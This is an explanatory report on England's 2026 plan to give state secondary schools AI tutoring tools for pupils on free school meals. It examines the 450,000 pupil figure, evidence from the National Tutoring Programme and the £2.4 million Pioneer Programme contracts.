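# England's plan for AI tutoring of disadvantaged pupils by the end of 2027

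## What was announced in January 2026 and whom it would reach

England's plan for AI tutoring is a government scheme to give state schools software that tutors pupils individually, intended mainly for pupils from poorer families. The Department for Education (DfE), which runs schools policy for England, announced it on 26 January 2026 and said schools would have the tools by the end of 2027. The DfE argues that software could give other children something close to the private tuition that richer families have long bought.

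The Department for Education (DfE) set out the commitments in a press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*. In the summer term of 2026, teachers and companies would start designing the tools together, which the DfE calls co-creation. Trials would begin in secondary schools later that year, and schools would be able to use the tools by the end of 2027. The DfE also promised practical training for school staff and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules for comparing AI models. The tools were to follow the national curriculum and complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. A few days later, the education minister Olivia Bailey added in a written answer to an MP, *Teaching Methods* (Bailey, 2026), that educators from across the country would be able to contribute to the design.

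The DfE did not say what the tutoring would cost, how many hours each pupil would get, or whether schools would have to pay. Chantler-Hicks (2026) pointed out in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, an article in the trade newspaper Schools Week, that it was also unclear how large a role human teachers and tutors would play.

The plan covers only England, because education is devolved and the DfE has no say over schools in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Some headlines wrongly applied it to the whole United Kingdom, including The Independent's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools* (2026). Whittaker (2026), in *Ministers to trial AI tutoring in England's schools*, correctly placed it in England from the start. Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*, began an answer about AI in schools that April by saying that the answer covered only England. All the pupil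 numbers below are also for England.

For this plan, an AI tutoring tool is software that uses AI to give a pupil individual help on a school subject, such as questions, hints and feedback. Suppose a Year 9 pupil has to solve 3(x + 2) = 18 and types x = 16/3. The program sends the question and the pupil's working to a language model, which is AI that generates text, along with standing instructions to stay on the topic, keep to the curriculum and not give away the answer. The model can infer from the working that the pupil probably multiplied the x by 3 but forgot to multiply the 2. It might reply with a question about what the 3 outside the bracket applies to. If the pupil tries again and still doesn't get x = 4, the next hint is more explicit. Afterwards the tool may set another question with a bracket to check whether the pupil has understood, and add a note for the teacher that the pupil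 is shaky on expanding brackets. Designs vary a lot. Older programs choose exercises and hints from a stored bank, and in some newer ones a human tutor reads each message before the pupil does.

### Disadvantaged pupils and the GCSE gap

In this plan, a disadvantaged pupil is one eligible for free school meals. Until the summer of 2026, pupils usually qualified if their family received Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and earned less than £7,400 a year after tax, not counting benefits. The Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics* reports that 26.5% of pupils in state schools, or just over 2.2 million children, were eligible in the January 2026 school census.

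That share is an imperfect measure of poverty. Since April 2018, a child who qualified has kept the entitlement even if the family's income later rose, so children joined the group but seldom left it. Ministers introduced this protection while Universal Credit replaced older benefits. In *It's time to start planning for changes to FSM eligibility*, Julius, a research director at the National Foundation for Educational Research, puts the share at 15.4% in 2018-19 and attributes most of the rise since then to this rule.

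The DfE's headline number covers Years 9 to 11, when pupils are aged 13 to 16. These years end with GCSEs, national exams taken subject by subject and graded from 9 (the highest) to 1. Grade 5 counts as a "strong pass", and one of the government's headline measures is the percentage of pupils who reach it in both maths and English, where either language or literature counts. Chantler-Hicks reported that 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils did so in 2024-25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils.

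These two percentages use a wider definition of disadvantage than the plan does. The Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance* counts pupils as disadvantaged if they were eligible for free school meals at any point in the past six years, or if they have been in local authority care or adopted from it. These pupils made up 28.2% of the year group in 2024-25. Statisticians put the gap at 27.3 percentage points, the same as a year earlier and about two points wider than in 2018-19.

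The provisional edition of the same statistics, the Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance*, recorded 625,673 state-school pupils at the end of Year 11. If 28.2% of them were disadvantaged, that is about 176,000 pupils, of whom roughly 45,000 got the two grade 5s and 131,000 did not. About 48,000 more would have to get those grades each year for disadvantaged pupils to match the rest. The government has committed to halving the gap between poorer children and their peers, and on this measure that would mean about 24,000 more pupils a year. Both numbers are much smaller than 450,000.

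The Education Policy Institute (EPI, 2026), an independent research body, tracks the gap with a steadier definition, which counts as disadvantaged any pupil who has ever been eligible for free school meals. It estimates that disadvantaged pupils were 19.0 months behind in GCSE English and maths in 2025, the joint-widest gap since its series began in 2013 and a month wider than before the pandemic. EPI also found that higher absence among disadvantaged pupils can account for all of the widening between 2019 and 2023. Tutoring software used only in lessons will not reach pupils who are absent.

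### Where the 450,000 comes from

The Department for Education (DfE) estimated that the tools could reach up to 450,000 pupils on free school meals each year, counting only Years 9 to 11. This is the number of pupils who would qualify. Nobody committed to reaching that number, and the DfE attached no money to individual pupils. The press release does not show how the DfE calculated the figure, but the calculation is simple to redo by multiplying the size of each year group by the share of pupils eligible.

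The Department for Education's *Parent, Pupil and Learner Voice Technical report* (2025), which explains how to draw a survey sample, gives year-group sizes for mainstream state schools. In September 2025, 643,544 pupils moved up into Year 9, 635,376 into Year 10 and 620,817 into Year 11, a total of 1,899,737.

The share of eligible pupils is less certain. It was 28.8% across the five year groups of secondary school, according to the same report, which would make about 547,000 of the 1,899,737 pupils eligible. This estimate is probably too high for the older pupils, because eligibility peaks in Year 6 (at 31.6% in January 2026) and then declines with age.

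A lower bound can be estimated from the same children's eligibility in 2021-22, when they were in Years 5, 6 and 7. The Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics* (2025) gives the shares of pupils who were eligible in those year groups as 26.0%, 25.4% and 24.6%. Under the protection described above, hardly any of these children can have lost their eligibility since, and some will have gained it. Applying the three shares to the three year groups gives about 481,000 pupils.

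| Share of pupils eligible | Years 9 to 11 | Years 9 and 10 only |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for those year groups in 2021-22 (23.0%, 22.1%, 21.1%) | 419,000 | 288,000 |
| Share that 450,000 implies (23.7%) | 450,000 | 303,000 |
| Floor: same children's shares in 2021-22 (26.0%, 25.4%, 24.6%) | 481,000 | 329,000 |
| Ceiling: share across all of secondary school (28.8%) | 547,000 | 368,000 |

These figures are imprecise, partly because the 2021-22 shares include special schools and the headcounts do not. Including special schools would add about 52,000 pupils across the three year groups, about half of them eligible. But the estimates are good enough to show that the DfE's number is about right for three year groups and, if anything, low. The true count in 2025-26 was probably around half a million. Officials may have used an older census or rounded down to be safe.

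The phrase "up to 450,000" is odd, because the number is too small to be a limit on how many pupils qualify. It would be accurate as a forecast of use only if nearly every secondary school in England adopted a tool and nearly every eligible pupil logged in. If half of schools adopted one and half of their eligible pupils used it regularly, about 112,000 pupils would be using the tools. Nobody has published such an estimate with the plan, and take-up of earlier school software has often been disappointing.

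### The April call: two year groups, same number

On 16 April 2026 the government invited companies to bid for the work. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* set narrower terms than January's announcement. The tools would be for pupils in Years 9 and 10 and would cover English, maths, science and modern foreign languages, whereas January's announcement had also included Year 11 and had named no subjects. The promise about timing also changed slightly. The government now aimed to make "successful tools" available nationally from 2027, which allows for the possibility that some will fail.

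Ministers again said that the tools could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, although the specification no longer covered a third of the pupils on whom that figure was based. Years 9 and 10 had 1,278,920 pupils in mainstream schools. About 303,000 of them would be disadvantaged at the share implied by the DfE's figure, and 368,000 at the ceiling of 28.8%. Reaching 450,000 would require more than 35% of pupils in Years 9 and 10 to be eligible, and no year group from reception to Year 11 has a share that high.

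Most likely, somebody carried January's figure over and nobody recalculated it. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), the team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that works on the scheme with the DfE, tied the number directly to Years 9 and 10 on its web page *AI Classroom Tutors*. That wording appears in the version archived in July 2026, after officials had chosen eight companies. The number could instead describe the eventual reach, with Year 11 joining later, since the government wrote in April of tools with the potential to scale up, but i.AI's wording makes this less plausible.

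The meaning of "on free school meals" has changed since January. From September 2026 every child in a household on Universal Credit qualifies, whatever the household earns. Julius describes two categories: "targeted" meals under the old £7,400 limit, which also bring the school extra money for disadvantaged pupils (the pupil premium), and "expanded" meals for the remaining households, which do not. Bailey (2025), in *Free School Meals*, expected the wider eligibility to give over 500,000 more children a free meal. The old protection also ended in September 2026, and Bailey conceded that the department had not yet analysed which pupils might lose their meals.

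The expansion does not seem to account for the April figure of 450,000. Adding 500,000 to the 2.2 million children already eligible would bring the share across all state schools to about 32.5%. At that share, Years 9 and 10 would contain about 415,000 eligible pupils, and older year groups tend to fall below the average for compulsory schooling. The expansion matters more for checking in 2028 how many disadvantaged pupils the tools have reached. That will require knowing whether the DfE means the targeted group or both, which it did not specify in either press release.

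Leaving out Year 11 also delays any effect the plan could have on exam results. If a school first gets a tool in December 2027, its pupils then in Year 10 will sit their GCSEs in the summer of 2029, and those in Year 9 will sit theirs in 2030. If use stays confined to those two year groups, the first national results that could reflect it will come out in August 2029, apart from any effect of the trials on the few schools that take part, so evidence before then has to come from experiments.

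### Trials, effect sizes and months' progress

In January the DfE supported its case by citing an estimate from the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the charity that funds and summarises trials of teaching methods in England, that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by around five months. By April the figure had become "up to 5 months", which presents an average as a maximum. Chantler-Hicks noted that the underlying studies tested tuition by a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult. Becky Francis, the EEF's chief executive, said in the same article that the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

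Researchers need a fair comparison to judge whether software can do anything similar. Pupils who choose to use a tutoring program may be keener than those who don't, and schools that buy one may differ from schools that can't afford it, so a gap in scores between users and non-users is weak evidence that the program works. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) deals with this by assigning pupils, classes or whole schools to groups at random. One group gets the tool, and the control group carries on without it or gets something else. The groups should then be alike on average in every other respect, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the tool, if it is larger than chance would be likely to produce.

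Different trials use different tests, and a gain of five marks can be large on one and trivial on another. Researchers therefore convert the difference into an effect size:

effect size = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. In a hypothetical trial, 100 of 200 Year 10 pupils are chosen at random to use an AI tutor for a term, and then all 200 sit the same maths test. If the tutored group averages 60 marks, the other group averages 55 and the SD is 20, the effect size is (60 − 55) ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD.

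An effect of 0.25 SD means little to most parents or head teachers, so the EEF translates effect sizes into months' progress. It roughly assumes that a typical pupil progresses by about one standard deviation in a year, which makes a quarter of a standard deviation equal to three months. The five months that the DfE cited for human tutors corresponds to an effect of about 0.4 SD, or a lead of eight marks in this example. Three months' progress does not mean that a pupil saved three months of school, and because the same conversion applies at every age, it can only be approximate for any one year group. EPI's 19-month gap is also expressed in months, but subtracting five from 19 is valid only if both figures define a month's progress in the same way.

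The 0.25 is more trustworthy if it comes from a larger trial. When researchers randomise individual pupils into two equal groups of n, the typical error from chance is roughly √(2/n) standard deviations. With 100 pupils in each group, that error is 0.14 and the usual 95% range runs from just below zero to about 0.53, or from no benefit to more than half a year. With 1,000 in each group, the error falls to about 0.045 and the range narrows to between 0.16 and 0.34, or about two to four months. Trials that randomise whole schools need more pupils to be as precise, because pupils in the same school resemble one another and each extra pupil adds less information.

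An effect size also depends on what the control group was doing. A tool that beats an ordinary homework sheet by 0.25 SD may well add nothing for a pupil who already sees a human tutor twice a week. A trial that compares two kinds of software cannot show whether either is better than using no software.

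## The National Tutoring Programme and the evidence for human tutors

The DfE's figure of five months is an average from studies in which adults tutored children. Between 2020 and 2024, the government subsidised about six million courses of human tutoring across England, and evaluations mostly found gains of a month or less.

### The studies behind the five months

The figure comes from the Education Endowment Foundation's *One to one tuition*, a web page that averages the results of 123 studies from seven countries. Some studies involved digital technology and had similar results, but the EEF defines one to one tuition as teaching by an adult. The EEF last updated the review in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so none of the 123 studies can have tested the kind of tool the government now wants.

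Pupils gained about six months in primary schools but four in secondary schools, and about six months in literacy but only two in maths. For the plan's pupils in Years 9 and 10, four months is therefore a better starting point than the average of five, and the figure for maths may be closer to two.

The EEF rates the evidence as moderate because many of the studies were not independent and the results varied widely, for reasons the reviewers could not explain. Organisations that evaluate their own programmes tend to report larger effects. Tutoring by teaching assistants had smaller effects on average. English studies typically found extra benefits for pupils on free school meals.

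Tutoring seemed to work best in sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week for up to ten weeks, which comes to 15 to 25 hours over the full ten weeks. The EEF also advises schools to provide tutoring in addition to normal lessons and link it to what the class is learning. One-to-one tuition did not always work better than groups of two or three, so the kind of teaching that a very small group allows may matter more than the exact number of pupils.

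### Who gets a private tutor

Chantler-Hicks reported that the DfE called access to tutoring "deeply unequal". *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), by the Sutton Trust, a charity that campaigns on social mobility, shows a smaller gap by income than that phrase suggests. In the first half of 2025, 29% of secondary pupils in England and Wales said they had ever had a private tutor, up from 18% in 2005. The share was 30% in the best-off households and 23% in the worst-off.

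The real gap is probably wider, because the survey left out private schools and counted a pupil who had three lessons the same as one who had a weekly tutor for years. Use of private tutors also varied by region and ethnicity. In London, 45% of pupils had been to a private tutor, compared with 27% in the rest of England. In deprived areas, the figure was 65% for Black pupils and 10% for White pupils. Eligibility for free school meals is therefore only a rough guide to who goes without private tutoring.

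Families buy tutoring most often for Year 11, the exam year. The survey's figure for that year group was 25%, compared with 10% for Year 10, the next highest. The government dropped Year 11 from its specification in April.

Prices are harder to establish. The Sutton Trust's *Private tuition still common for secondary school pupils* (2018) gave a typical rate of about £24 an hour. Even at that old price, an hour a week for 30 weeks would cost £720, nearly a tenth of the £7,400 a family could earn before losing free school meals under the previous rules.

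### How the National Tutoring Programme worked

The National Tutoring Programme (NTP) began in November 2020 to help pupils catch up after the pandemic closed schools to most of them. It was meant above all for disadvantaged pupils. Schools could eventually find tutors in three ways:

- **Tuition partners** were outside organisations that the government had approved.
- **Academic mentors** were staff whom schools employed to give intensive support.
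- **School-led tutoring**, which started in 2021-22, let schools use their own teachers and assistants or find tutors locally.

In 2021-22 the state paid 70% of the cost of tuition partners, 75% of the cost of school-led tutoring and 95% of a mentor's core salary, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Tutoring Programme Year 2* (Lucas, Moore and colleagues, 2023). About nine in ten tutored pupils in Years 6 and 11 had school-led tutoring. Most of this was in groups rather than one-to-one, and the guidance recommended three pupils to a tutor and allowed up to six.

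The subsidy then fell every year, and schools dropped out as it fell. The figures below for courses and schools come from the Department for Education's *National Tutoring Programme* (2024).

| School year | Share of cost the state paid | Schools taking part | Courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 70% to 95%, by route | 87.4% | 2,215,386 |
| 2022-23 | 60% | 73.8% | 2,142,822 |
| 2023-24 | 50% | 59.4% | 1,500,033 |

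The total was 6,168,958 courses, including 310,717 from the first year. This exceeded the six million promised by the former prime minister, according to a review of the scheme by UPP (2025). The total is an estimate, however, because schools did not report courses. Statisticians divided each school's tutoring hours by its number of tutored pupils. They then counted one course per pupil if the average was up to 16 hours, two if it was up to 31, and so on. The number of pupils tutored is more informative. It was about 1.47 million in 2022-23 and 1.07 million in 2023-24, with an average of 15 to 17 hours each.

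The NTP's budget was part of the £3.5 billion that the government announced for all school recovery schemes over four years, a figure given in the National Audit Office's *Education recovery in schools in England* (2023). Booth's *£220m catch-up cash went unspent, watchdog finds* reported that £226 million of the recovery money went unspent. Schools Week's *NTP what lessons can we learn from year one* reported that the EEF allocated £80 million for tuition partners in the first year and that 232,892 pupils enrolled, which works out at about £340 a pupil.

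In 2022-23 mainstream schools received at least £162 for each pupil who qualified for the pupil premium, and in 2023-24 at least £67.50. Schools had to pay the rest of the bill themselves, so the amount of tutoring this funding would support halved in one year, from about £270 to about £135 per eligible pupil.

One-to-one tuition cost more. Schools paid an average of £167 to £180 for a subsidised block of 15 hours in 2020-21, according to the Education Endowment Foundation. If the state was paying 70%, as it did for tuition partners a year later, the full price was between £560 and £600, or just under £40 an hour. Fifteen hours for each of the 450,000 pupils in the AI plan would then cost roughly £250 million to £270 million a year at 2020-21 prices, which helps explain why ministers find software attractive.

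### Which pupils the tutors reached

The government at first expected 65% of the pupils with tuition partners to be disadvantaged, but it dropped that target in the second year, according to the report *Tutoring The New Landscape*. In the programme's last year, schools favoured poorer pupils, though most of those they chose were not poor. Of the pupils tutored that year, 45.2% had been eligible for free school meals at some point in the previous six years, compared with 27% of all pupils.

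Moore, Morton and colleagues (2024), in *National Tutoring Programme Year 3 Impact Report*, counted 125,217 Year 11 pupils who qualified for the pupil premium in 2022-23. Of these, 56,568 (45%) had tutoring, compared with 31% of other Year 11 pupils. Even with a 60% subsidy, more than half of the disadvantaged pupils in the GCSE year got no tutoring from the programme.

This means the NTP could have narrowed the attainment gap only slightly. If every tutored pupil had gained the full five months, disadvantaged pupils would have gained 0.45 × 5 months on average and the others 0.31 × 5, narrowing the gap by about 0.7 months. EPI puts the gap at GCSE at 19 months. The same limit applies to an AI tutor that schools give to whole classes, unless disadvantaged pupils use it much more than their classmates or gain much more from it.

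### What the evaluators measured

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) led the evaluations. Its first-year evaluation covered only tuition partners, and the Education Endowment Foundation's *National Tutoring Programme* gives the average result as zero months' progress. NFER did find that disadvantaged Year 11 pupils got higher grades in schools where a large share of them took part. But the pandemic closed schools again that winter, teachers set the GCSE grades, and Year 6 pupils sat no national tests, so the first year provides little evidence either way.

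For the next two years the researchers had exam results but no randomised trial, because schools chose which pupils to tutor. Teachers picked pupils who were struggling, so lower grades among tutored pupils than among their classmates would not show that tutoring had failed.

The evaluators tried to get round this with two comparisons. The first compared everyone in the year group at NTP schools with everyone in the year group at similar schools outside the programme, whether or not they had a tutor. Which pupils a school picked for tutoring therefore doesn't affect the result, but including untutored pupils makes the measured effect smaller. The second comparison included only pupils who had been tutored the year before. It compared those who got another year of tutoring with those whose schools no longer offered it. All the pupils in the group that continued had a tutor, but this comparison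 measures only the benefit of a further year.

The table gives the effects on maths scores in standard deviations, from Lucas and colleagues for 2021-22 and Moore and colleagues for 2022-23.

| Programme | Year 6, whole year group | Year 6, tutored pupils | Year 11, whole year group | Year 11, tutored pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-led, 2021-22 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| Mentors and tuition partners, 2021-22 | 0.007 | 0.005 | −0.028 | −0.065 |
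| All routes, 2022-23 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.016 | −0.014 |

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2025) counts an effect of 0.05 to 0.09 as one month's progress. No figure in the table is above that range. The 2022-23 results for English were even smaller, at most 0.052. Nobody evaluated the impact of the programme's fourth year.

The evidence is strongest for Year 6 maths, where pupils made gains in both years and a small benefit was still detectable a year later. The evidence for GCSEs is weak. School-led tutoring seemed to help tutored Year 11 pupils in 2021-22, with a 95% range of 0.014 to 0.134, but the corresponding estimate for all tutoring routes in 2022-23 was slightly below zero.

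### Why the gains fell short of five months

Part of the shortfall comes from how the effects were measured. Moore and colleagues argue that their estimates are too low and that the true effects may be in line with earlier research. They have good reason to suspect bias, because tutoring appeared to do harm, especially in Year 6, when they compared pupils who were tutored again with pupils at the same schools who were not. This is probably because schools kept tutoring the pupils who were furthest behind, and some of the same bias probably remains in the main comparison of tutored pupils.

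Because of this watering-down, the whole-year comparison for 2022-23 could understate the effect on pupils who had a maths tutor. It included only secondary schools that tutored at least 64% of Year 11. If exactly 64% had a tutor, half of those had help with maths, and nobody else's grades changed, the effect on a pupil with a maths tutor would be 0.016 ÷ (0.64 × 0.5) = 0.05 SD, or one month's progress. The top of the 95% range, 0.037, would give 0.12 SD, or two months. Bias in the choice of schools could move these numbers in either direction. Moore and colleagues cite research in which it ranged from −0.1 to 0.1 SD, which is more than any effect they found. Even so, the bias would have to be large to explain the gap between one month and five.

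Five months was the wrong comparison because the NTP mostly paid for small groups. Styles (2024), in *NTP*, gives the EEF's averages for small-group tuition as four months in primary schools and two in secondary schools. Styles, who heads NFER's work on classroom practice, adds that most of the underlying research was about reading. A GCSE result of one month or less is disappointing against the secondary average, but the shortfall is smaller than the comparison with five months suggests.

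Pupils also received less tutoring than the research recommends. According to Lucas and colleagues, the government advised courses of 12 to 15 hours, about half of what the EEF had found to work best for small groups. They also report that tutoring often replaced normal lessons when it should have added to them, and that schools had trouble finding good tutors and matching the sessions to the curriculum. Moore and colleagues suggest that schools tutor fewer pupils, for more than 20 hours each. Their evidence for this is from Year 6, and they found no such pattern at GCSE.

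More hours may not be the main answer, though. The Tutor Trust's *EEF Promising Programmes* describes a randomised trial in 105 schools, in which Year 6 pupils made three months' additional progress in maths after 12 hours with tutors from a single charity. Those tutors used one method with one age group, whereas the NTP had 33 tuition partners in its first year alone, and thousands of schools later made their own arrangements. Styles thinks this variety accounts for some of the weak results, and points to a recent American meta-analysis in which the effect of tutoring shrank as programmes grew.

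Software avoids some of these problems, because every school can get the same program and nobody has to recruit tutors. Schools would still have to find time for it, link it to lessons and get pupils to use it for long enough.

### After the subsidy

The government wanted tutoring to continue after the NTP and recommended that schools pay their share from the pupil premium, as NFER's *National Tutoring Programme evaluation and reflection* explains. Most heads wanted to keep offering tutoring but doubted they could afford to, according to NFER's *Evaluation of the National Tutoring Programme Year 3*. The subsidy ended in the summer of 2024.

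The Sutton Trust reports that 58% of teachers polled the following year said their school had cut its tutoring. The share of pupils who said they had received one-to-one or small-group tuition at school fell only from 22% in 2022-23 to 20% in 2024-25. Both findings could be true if schools gave shorter courses to nearly as many pupils, but a quarter of the pupils answered "don't know". Tutoring in school still reached a slightly larger share of the worst-off pupils (22%) than of the best-off (19%), the opposite of the pattern in private tutoring. In the National Education Union's *Sutton Trust on private tutoring*, general secretary Daniel Kebede said that ending the programme "pulled the rug from under schools".

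Schools clearly respond to price, since participation fell by 28 percentage points in two years while the state still paid at least half the bill. The DfE has left open whether schools will have to pay for the AI tools. If they do, the price of the tools could affect take-up as much as their quality.

### Does the evidence carry over to software?

Becky Francis of the EEF called the evidence on AI tutoring "in its infancy". Human tutoring, by contrast, is among the best-evidenced ways to help pupils who need extra support, she told Chantler-Hicks, and researchers understand well what makes it effective. She wants schools to monitor AI tutors carefully and keep them closely linked to classroom teaching.

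The objection is strong because it is unclear which part of human tutoring produces the gains. The EEF attributes them to closer interaction, more feedback and teaching that fits what the pupil already understands. A good program could plausibly supply all of that. But a human tutor also expects the pupil to turn up, notices when attention drifts and may be someone the pupil wants to please. Susannah Hardyman, a former head of the charity Action Tutoring, told Schools Week that AI could extend parts of tutoring when used with people who keep pupils engaged and earn their trust. The Tutor Trust welcomed the plan in *DfE announce new AI tuition tools* but argued that AI will never replace tutors as role models. The charity supplies human tutors, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A few researchers have compared AI and human tutors directly, including a team from Google DeepMind and the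 maths-learning company Eedi.

The government replies that trials will come first, and the DfE has promised to "robustly test" the tools. This is a reasonable answer if the trials are large enough, and the NTP's results suggest how large they need to be. If researchers randomise individual pupils, 50 in each group would be just enough to distinguish five months' progress from no effect. For an effect of 0.07 SD, which is typical of the better NTP results, each group would need more than 1,600 pupils.

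## The Pioneer Programme: paying companies to develop the tools

A trial of that size needs a tool that is ready to test, but in spring 2026 the government judged that no product on sale met its full specification. Through the Pioneer Programme, it is paying eight companies £300,000 each to improve their existing products and help write a national standard for AI tutors. The contracts do not include supplying tools to schools, so the tools will have to be bought separately before most pupils can use them.

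### From the first briefing to the contracts

The Department for Education (2026) began by asking companies how it might develop safe tools that follow the curriculum. It invited them to an online briefing in February and encouraged small firms, charities and social enterprises to take an interest. At that stage it valued the work at £1.5 million before VAT and expected to invite bids on 11 March. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), i.AI's parent department, issued the invitation five weeks after that date, with the budget raised to £2.4 million, and ran the purchase from then on.

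| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2026 | The DfE briefs companies online |
| 16 and 17 April | Ministers announce the programme and DSIT publishes the tender notice |
| 5 May | Deadline for companies to register interest |
| 6 May | DSIT publishes a second tender notice |
| 16 June | DSIT announces eight winners |
| 2 July | DSIT publishes a termination notice, then a new version of the award notice |
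| 3 July | DSIT publishes details of the contracts |
| 31 March 2027 | The contracts end |

Officials invited selected companies to compete, and others could register if they thought they met the conditions in the tender notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. The second tender notice, published a day after the deadline, probably opened the next stage, in which companies filled in a questionnaire about their products and expertise. DSIT received 53 bids, according to The Next Web's *Medly AI raises $8m*, so about one in seven won.

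Kenney (2026), in the Schools Week article *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*, reported that Google won a contract in June but had disappeared from the list of winners a few weeks later. PA Consulting, a management consultancy, took its place. The government would not discuss the negotiations, but said that it would be wrong to offer one supplier better terms than the others, and that when it can't agree terms it moves on to the next suitable bidder. This suggests that Google wanted changes to a contract that was meant to be identical for all eight companies. Google did not answer the newspaper's questions.

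The switch probably explains the termination notice of 2 July. The notice most likely applied only to Google's award and not to the whole programme, though DSIT has not confirmed this. Public bodies normally publish a termination notice when they abandon a purchase, but DSIT issued the new version of the award notice nine minutes later and the contract details the next day.

### What the £2.4 million pays for

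The Procurement Act 2023 sets the rules for most public purchasing, but it exempts some research and development services. DSIT used that exemption to run what it called an informal procedure, which borrowed some steps from the Act. It warned that its notices would leave out some of the information the usual rules require, so the public knows less about these contracts than about an ordinary purchase of the same size.

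The exemption also limits what the money can buy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's award notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (also the title of the tender notice), says the contracts "do not include the provision of AI Tutoring Tools". The government would buy those through a separate process. For now, it is mainly paying for the standard, a description of what a very good AI tutor should do. The companies are also supposed to "initiate the development" of tools that meet the standard, but not necessarily to finish them.

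DSIT justified the spending by arguing that there were few AI tutors, that they were narrow in scope and had little evidence behind them, and that not many offered full tutoring. But it still required every bidder to have a fairly mature product already in use with pupils of secondary school age. This could be a chatbot that answers curriculum questions, or a program that writes practice questions or gives feedback on pupils' work. Bidders also needed experience of working at large scale in either educational technology or AI, and strong expertise in the other, which a partner could provide.

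Eight contracts of £300,000 come to £2.4 million before VAT, or £2.88 million with it. The pre-VAT total is about £5 for each of the 450,000 pupils in the government's headline, and roughly 1% of the cost of giving them all 15 hours of human tutoring for one year. The funding per company is still generous by the standards of earlier schemes. The UK government's *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity* reports awards of £1 million to 16 companies for marking and feedback tools, an average of £62,500 each.

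The timetable for the next purchase is tight, because the Pioneer contracts end nine months before the end-of-2027 deadline that ministers set in January 2026. The Pioneer procurement took four and a half months from the first briefing to the contract details, even with the exemption. If the government began buying tools in April 2027 and took just as long, it would have contracts by mid-August, and schools could start using the tools in the autumn term. But a contract to supply schools across England could take longer, because it would be far larger and would not qualify for the exemption as research. Officials could start earlier, but they would then have to choose tools before the companies had finished their work.

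The government could meet the deadline more easily by publishing the standard, letting companies sell tools that meet it and leaving schools to pay. Ministers promised that tools would be "available to schools", and tools on sale to schools would fit that description. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* reported that the tools would be free to pupils, which would still be true if schools paid for them. The experience of the National Tutoring Programme suggests that many schools would then go without the tools.

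### The partner schools

Every bidder had to bring three or four state schools in England to help design its tool. Together, the schools needed at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10. At least three had to have an above-average share of pupils eligible for free school meals, which DSIT took to mean more than 25.7%. At most one could be selective.

Together, the eight companies should therefore have between 24 and 32 partner schools, with at least 4,000 pupils in the two year groups. That is enough to find out whether pupils understand the hints, whether teachers read the reports and whether the software runs on school computers. But the design work is not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much pupils learn. i.AI plans separate trials to measure that, including some through the DfE's EdTech Testbed.

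New software is also easier to introduce in these schools than in most. They needed satisfactory inspection results for leadership or overall quality, and could not have unresolved safeguarding problems or belong to an academy trust under a formal notice to improve. These conditions make sense because a struggling school has little time to help a company redesign its product. But a tool that works in a well-run school whose head volunteered for the project may not work in a school with high staff turnover and old laptops. DSIT seems to have anticipated this, because from September 2026 it could pair companies with additional schools, including some in poorer areas and some with weaker technology, though only "as needed".

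### Who owns the results

i.AI and its parent department own the standard and the information that schools and other participants share with the companies during the work. Each company owns the intellectual property it creates in its prototype under the contract, known as foreground intellectual property.

If a company builds a feature that recognises a common mistake in balancing chemical equations and chooses a hint to match, the company owns the code and can sell it. The government owns the part of the standard that describes what such a feature should do, and the partner schools' reports on using it.

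The government intends to publish its share in a "Reading Room", an online collection of findings for companies outside the programme, so that they don't repeat research taxpayers have already funded. DSIT said in the award notice that access details would follow within a week or so. *AI Classroom Tutors*, as archived on 2 July, still described the room as forthcoming.

Letting companies keep their prototypes makes it easier to recruit good companies, since £300,000 is a small part of what some of them spend. Medly AI, one of the eight, announced a £1.7 million investment round in 2025 and has since raised another $8 million, and its investors would be unlikely to want it to hand over its product. But the government will have helped pay for tools that it can't give to schools without paying again, and the notices don't set a price for that. The government's main protection is the published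 standard, because a rival could build to the same specification and charge less than the original eight. How well that works depends on how much useful detail goes into the Reading Room.

Some critics object to having a national standard, or at least to how the government is setting one. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises an article by the education researcher Ben Williamson on three years of English policy. Williamson describes a plan that moves straight from prototype to pilot to national use, and argues that it leaves no room for treating AI in schools as a contested matter that deserves wider democratic debate. The contracts fit that description fairly well, since they give teachers a say in how the tools should work but don't address whether schools should have AI tutors.

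### The Content Store and the digital curriculum

General-purpose language models are trained on text written for many countries and age groups. If a Year 9 pupil in Leeds asks one for help with fractions, it may explain a method the teacher doesn't use or assume something the class hasn't covered yet. Developers can reduce this problem by sending the model relevant teaching material with the pupil's question, or by checking its answers against such material. Both methods require a reliable supply of material.

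The government is trying to provide one through the AI Content Store, a library of publicly available educational resources funded jointly by the DfE and DSIT. According to the UK government's *AI in education*, the DfE had teachers and technology companies try a prototype at hackathons in June 2025 to see how it affected the performance of AI. In April 2026 the DfE offered developers "exploratory access" to the store for testing and development. The store will also host the Reading Room.

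The second resource is a machine-readable version of the national curriculum, which currently consists of documents written for teachers. Each piece of subject content would be a separate item that software could look up, with links to related items in the same subject or others. The links might show, for instance, that pupils need to be able to expand brackets before they can solve certain equations. A tutoring tool could then trace a wrong answer back to the earlier topic and offer practice on it.

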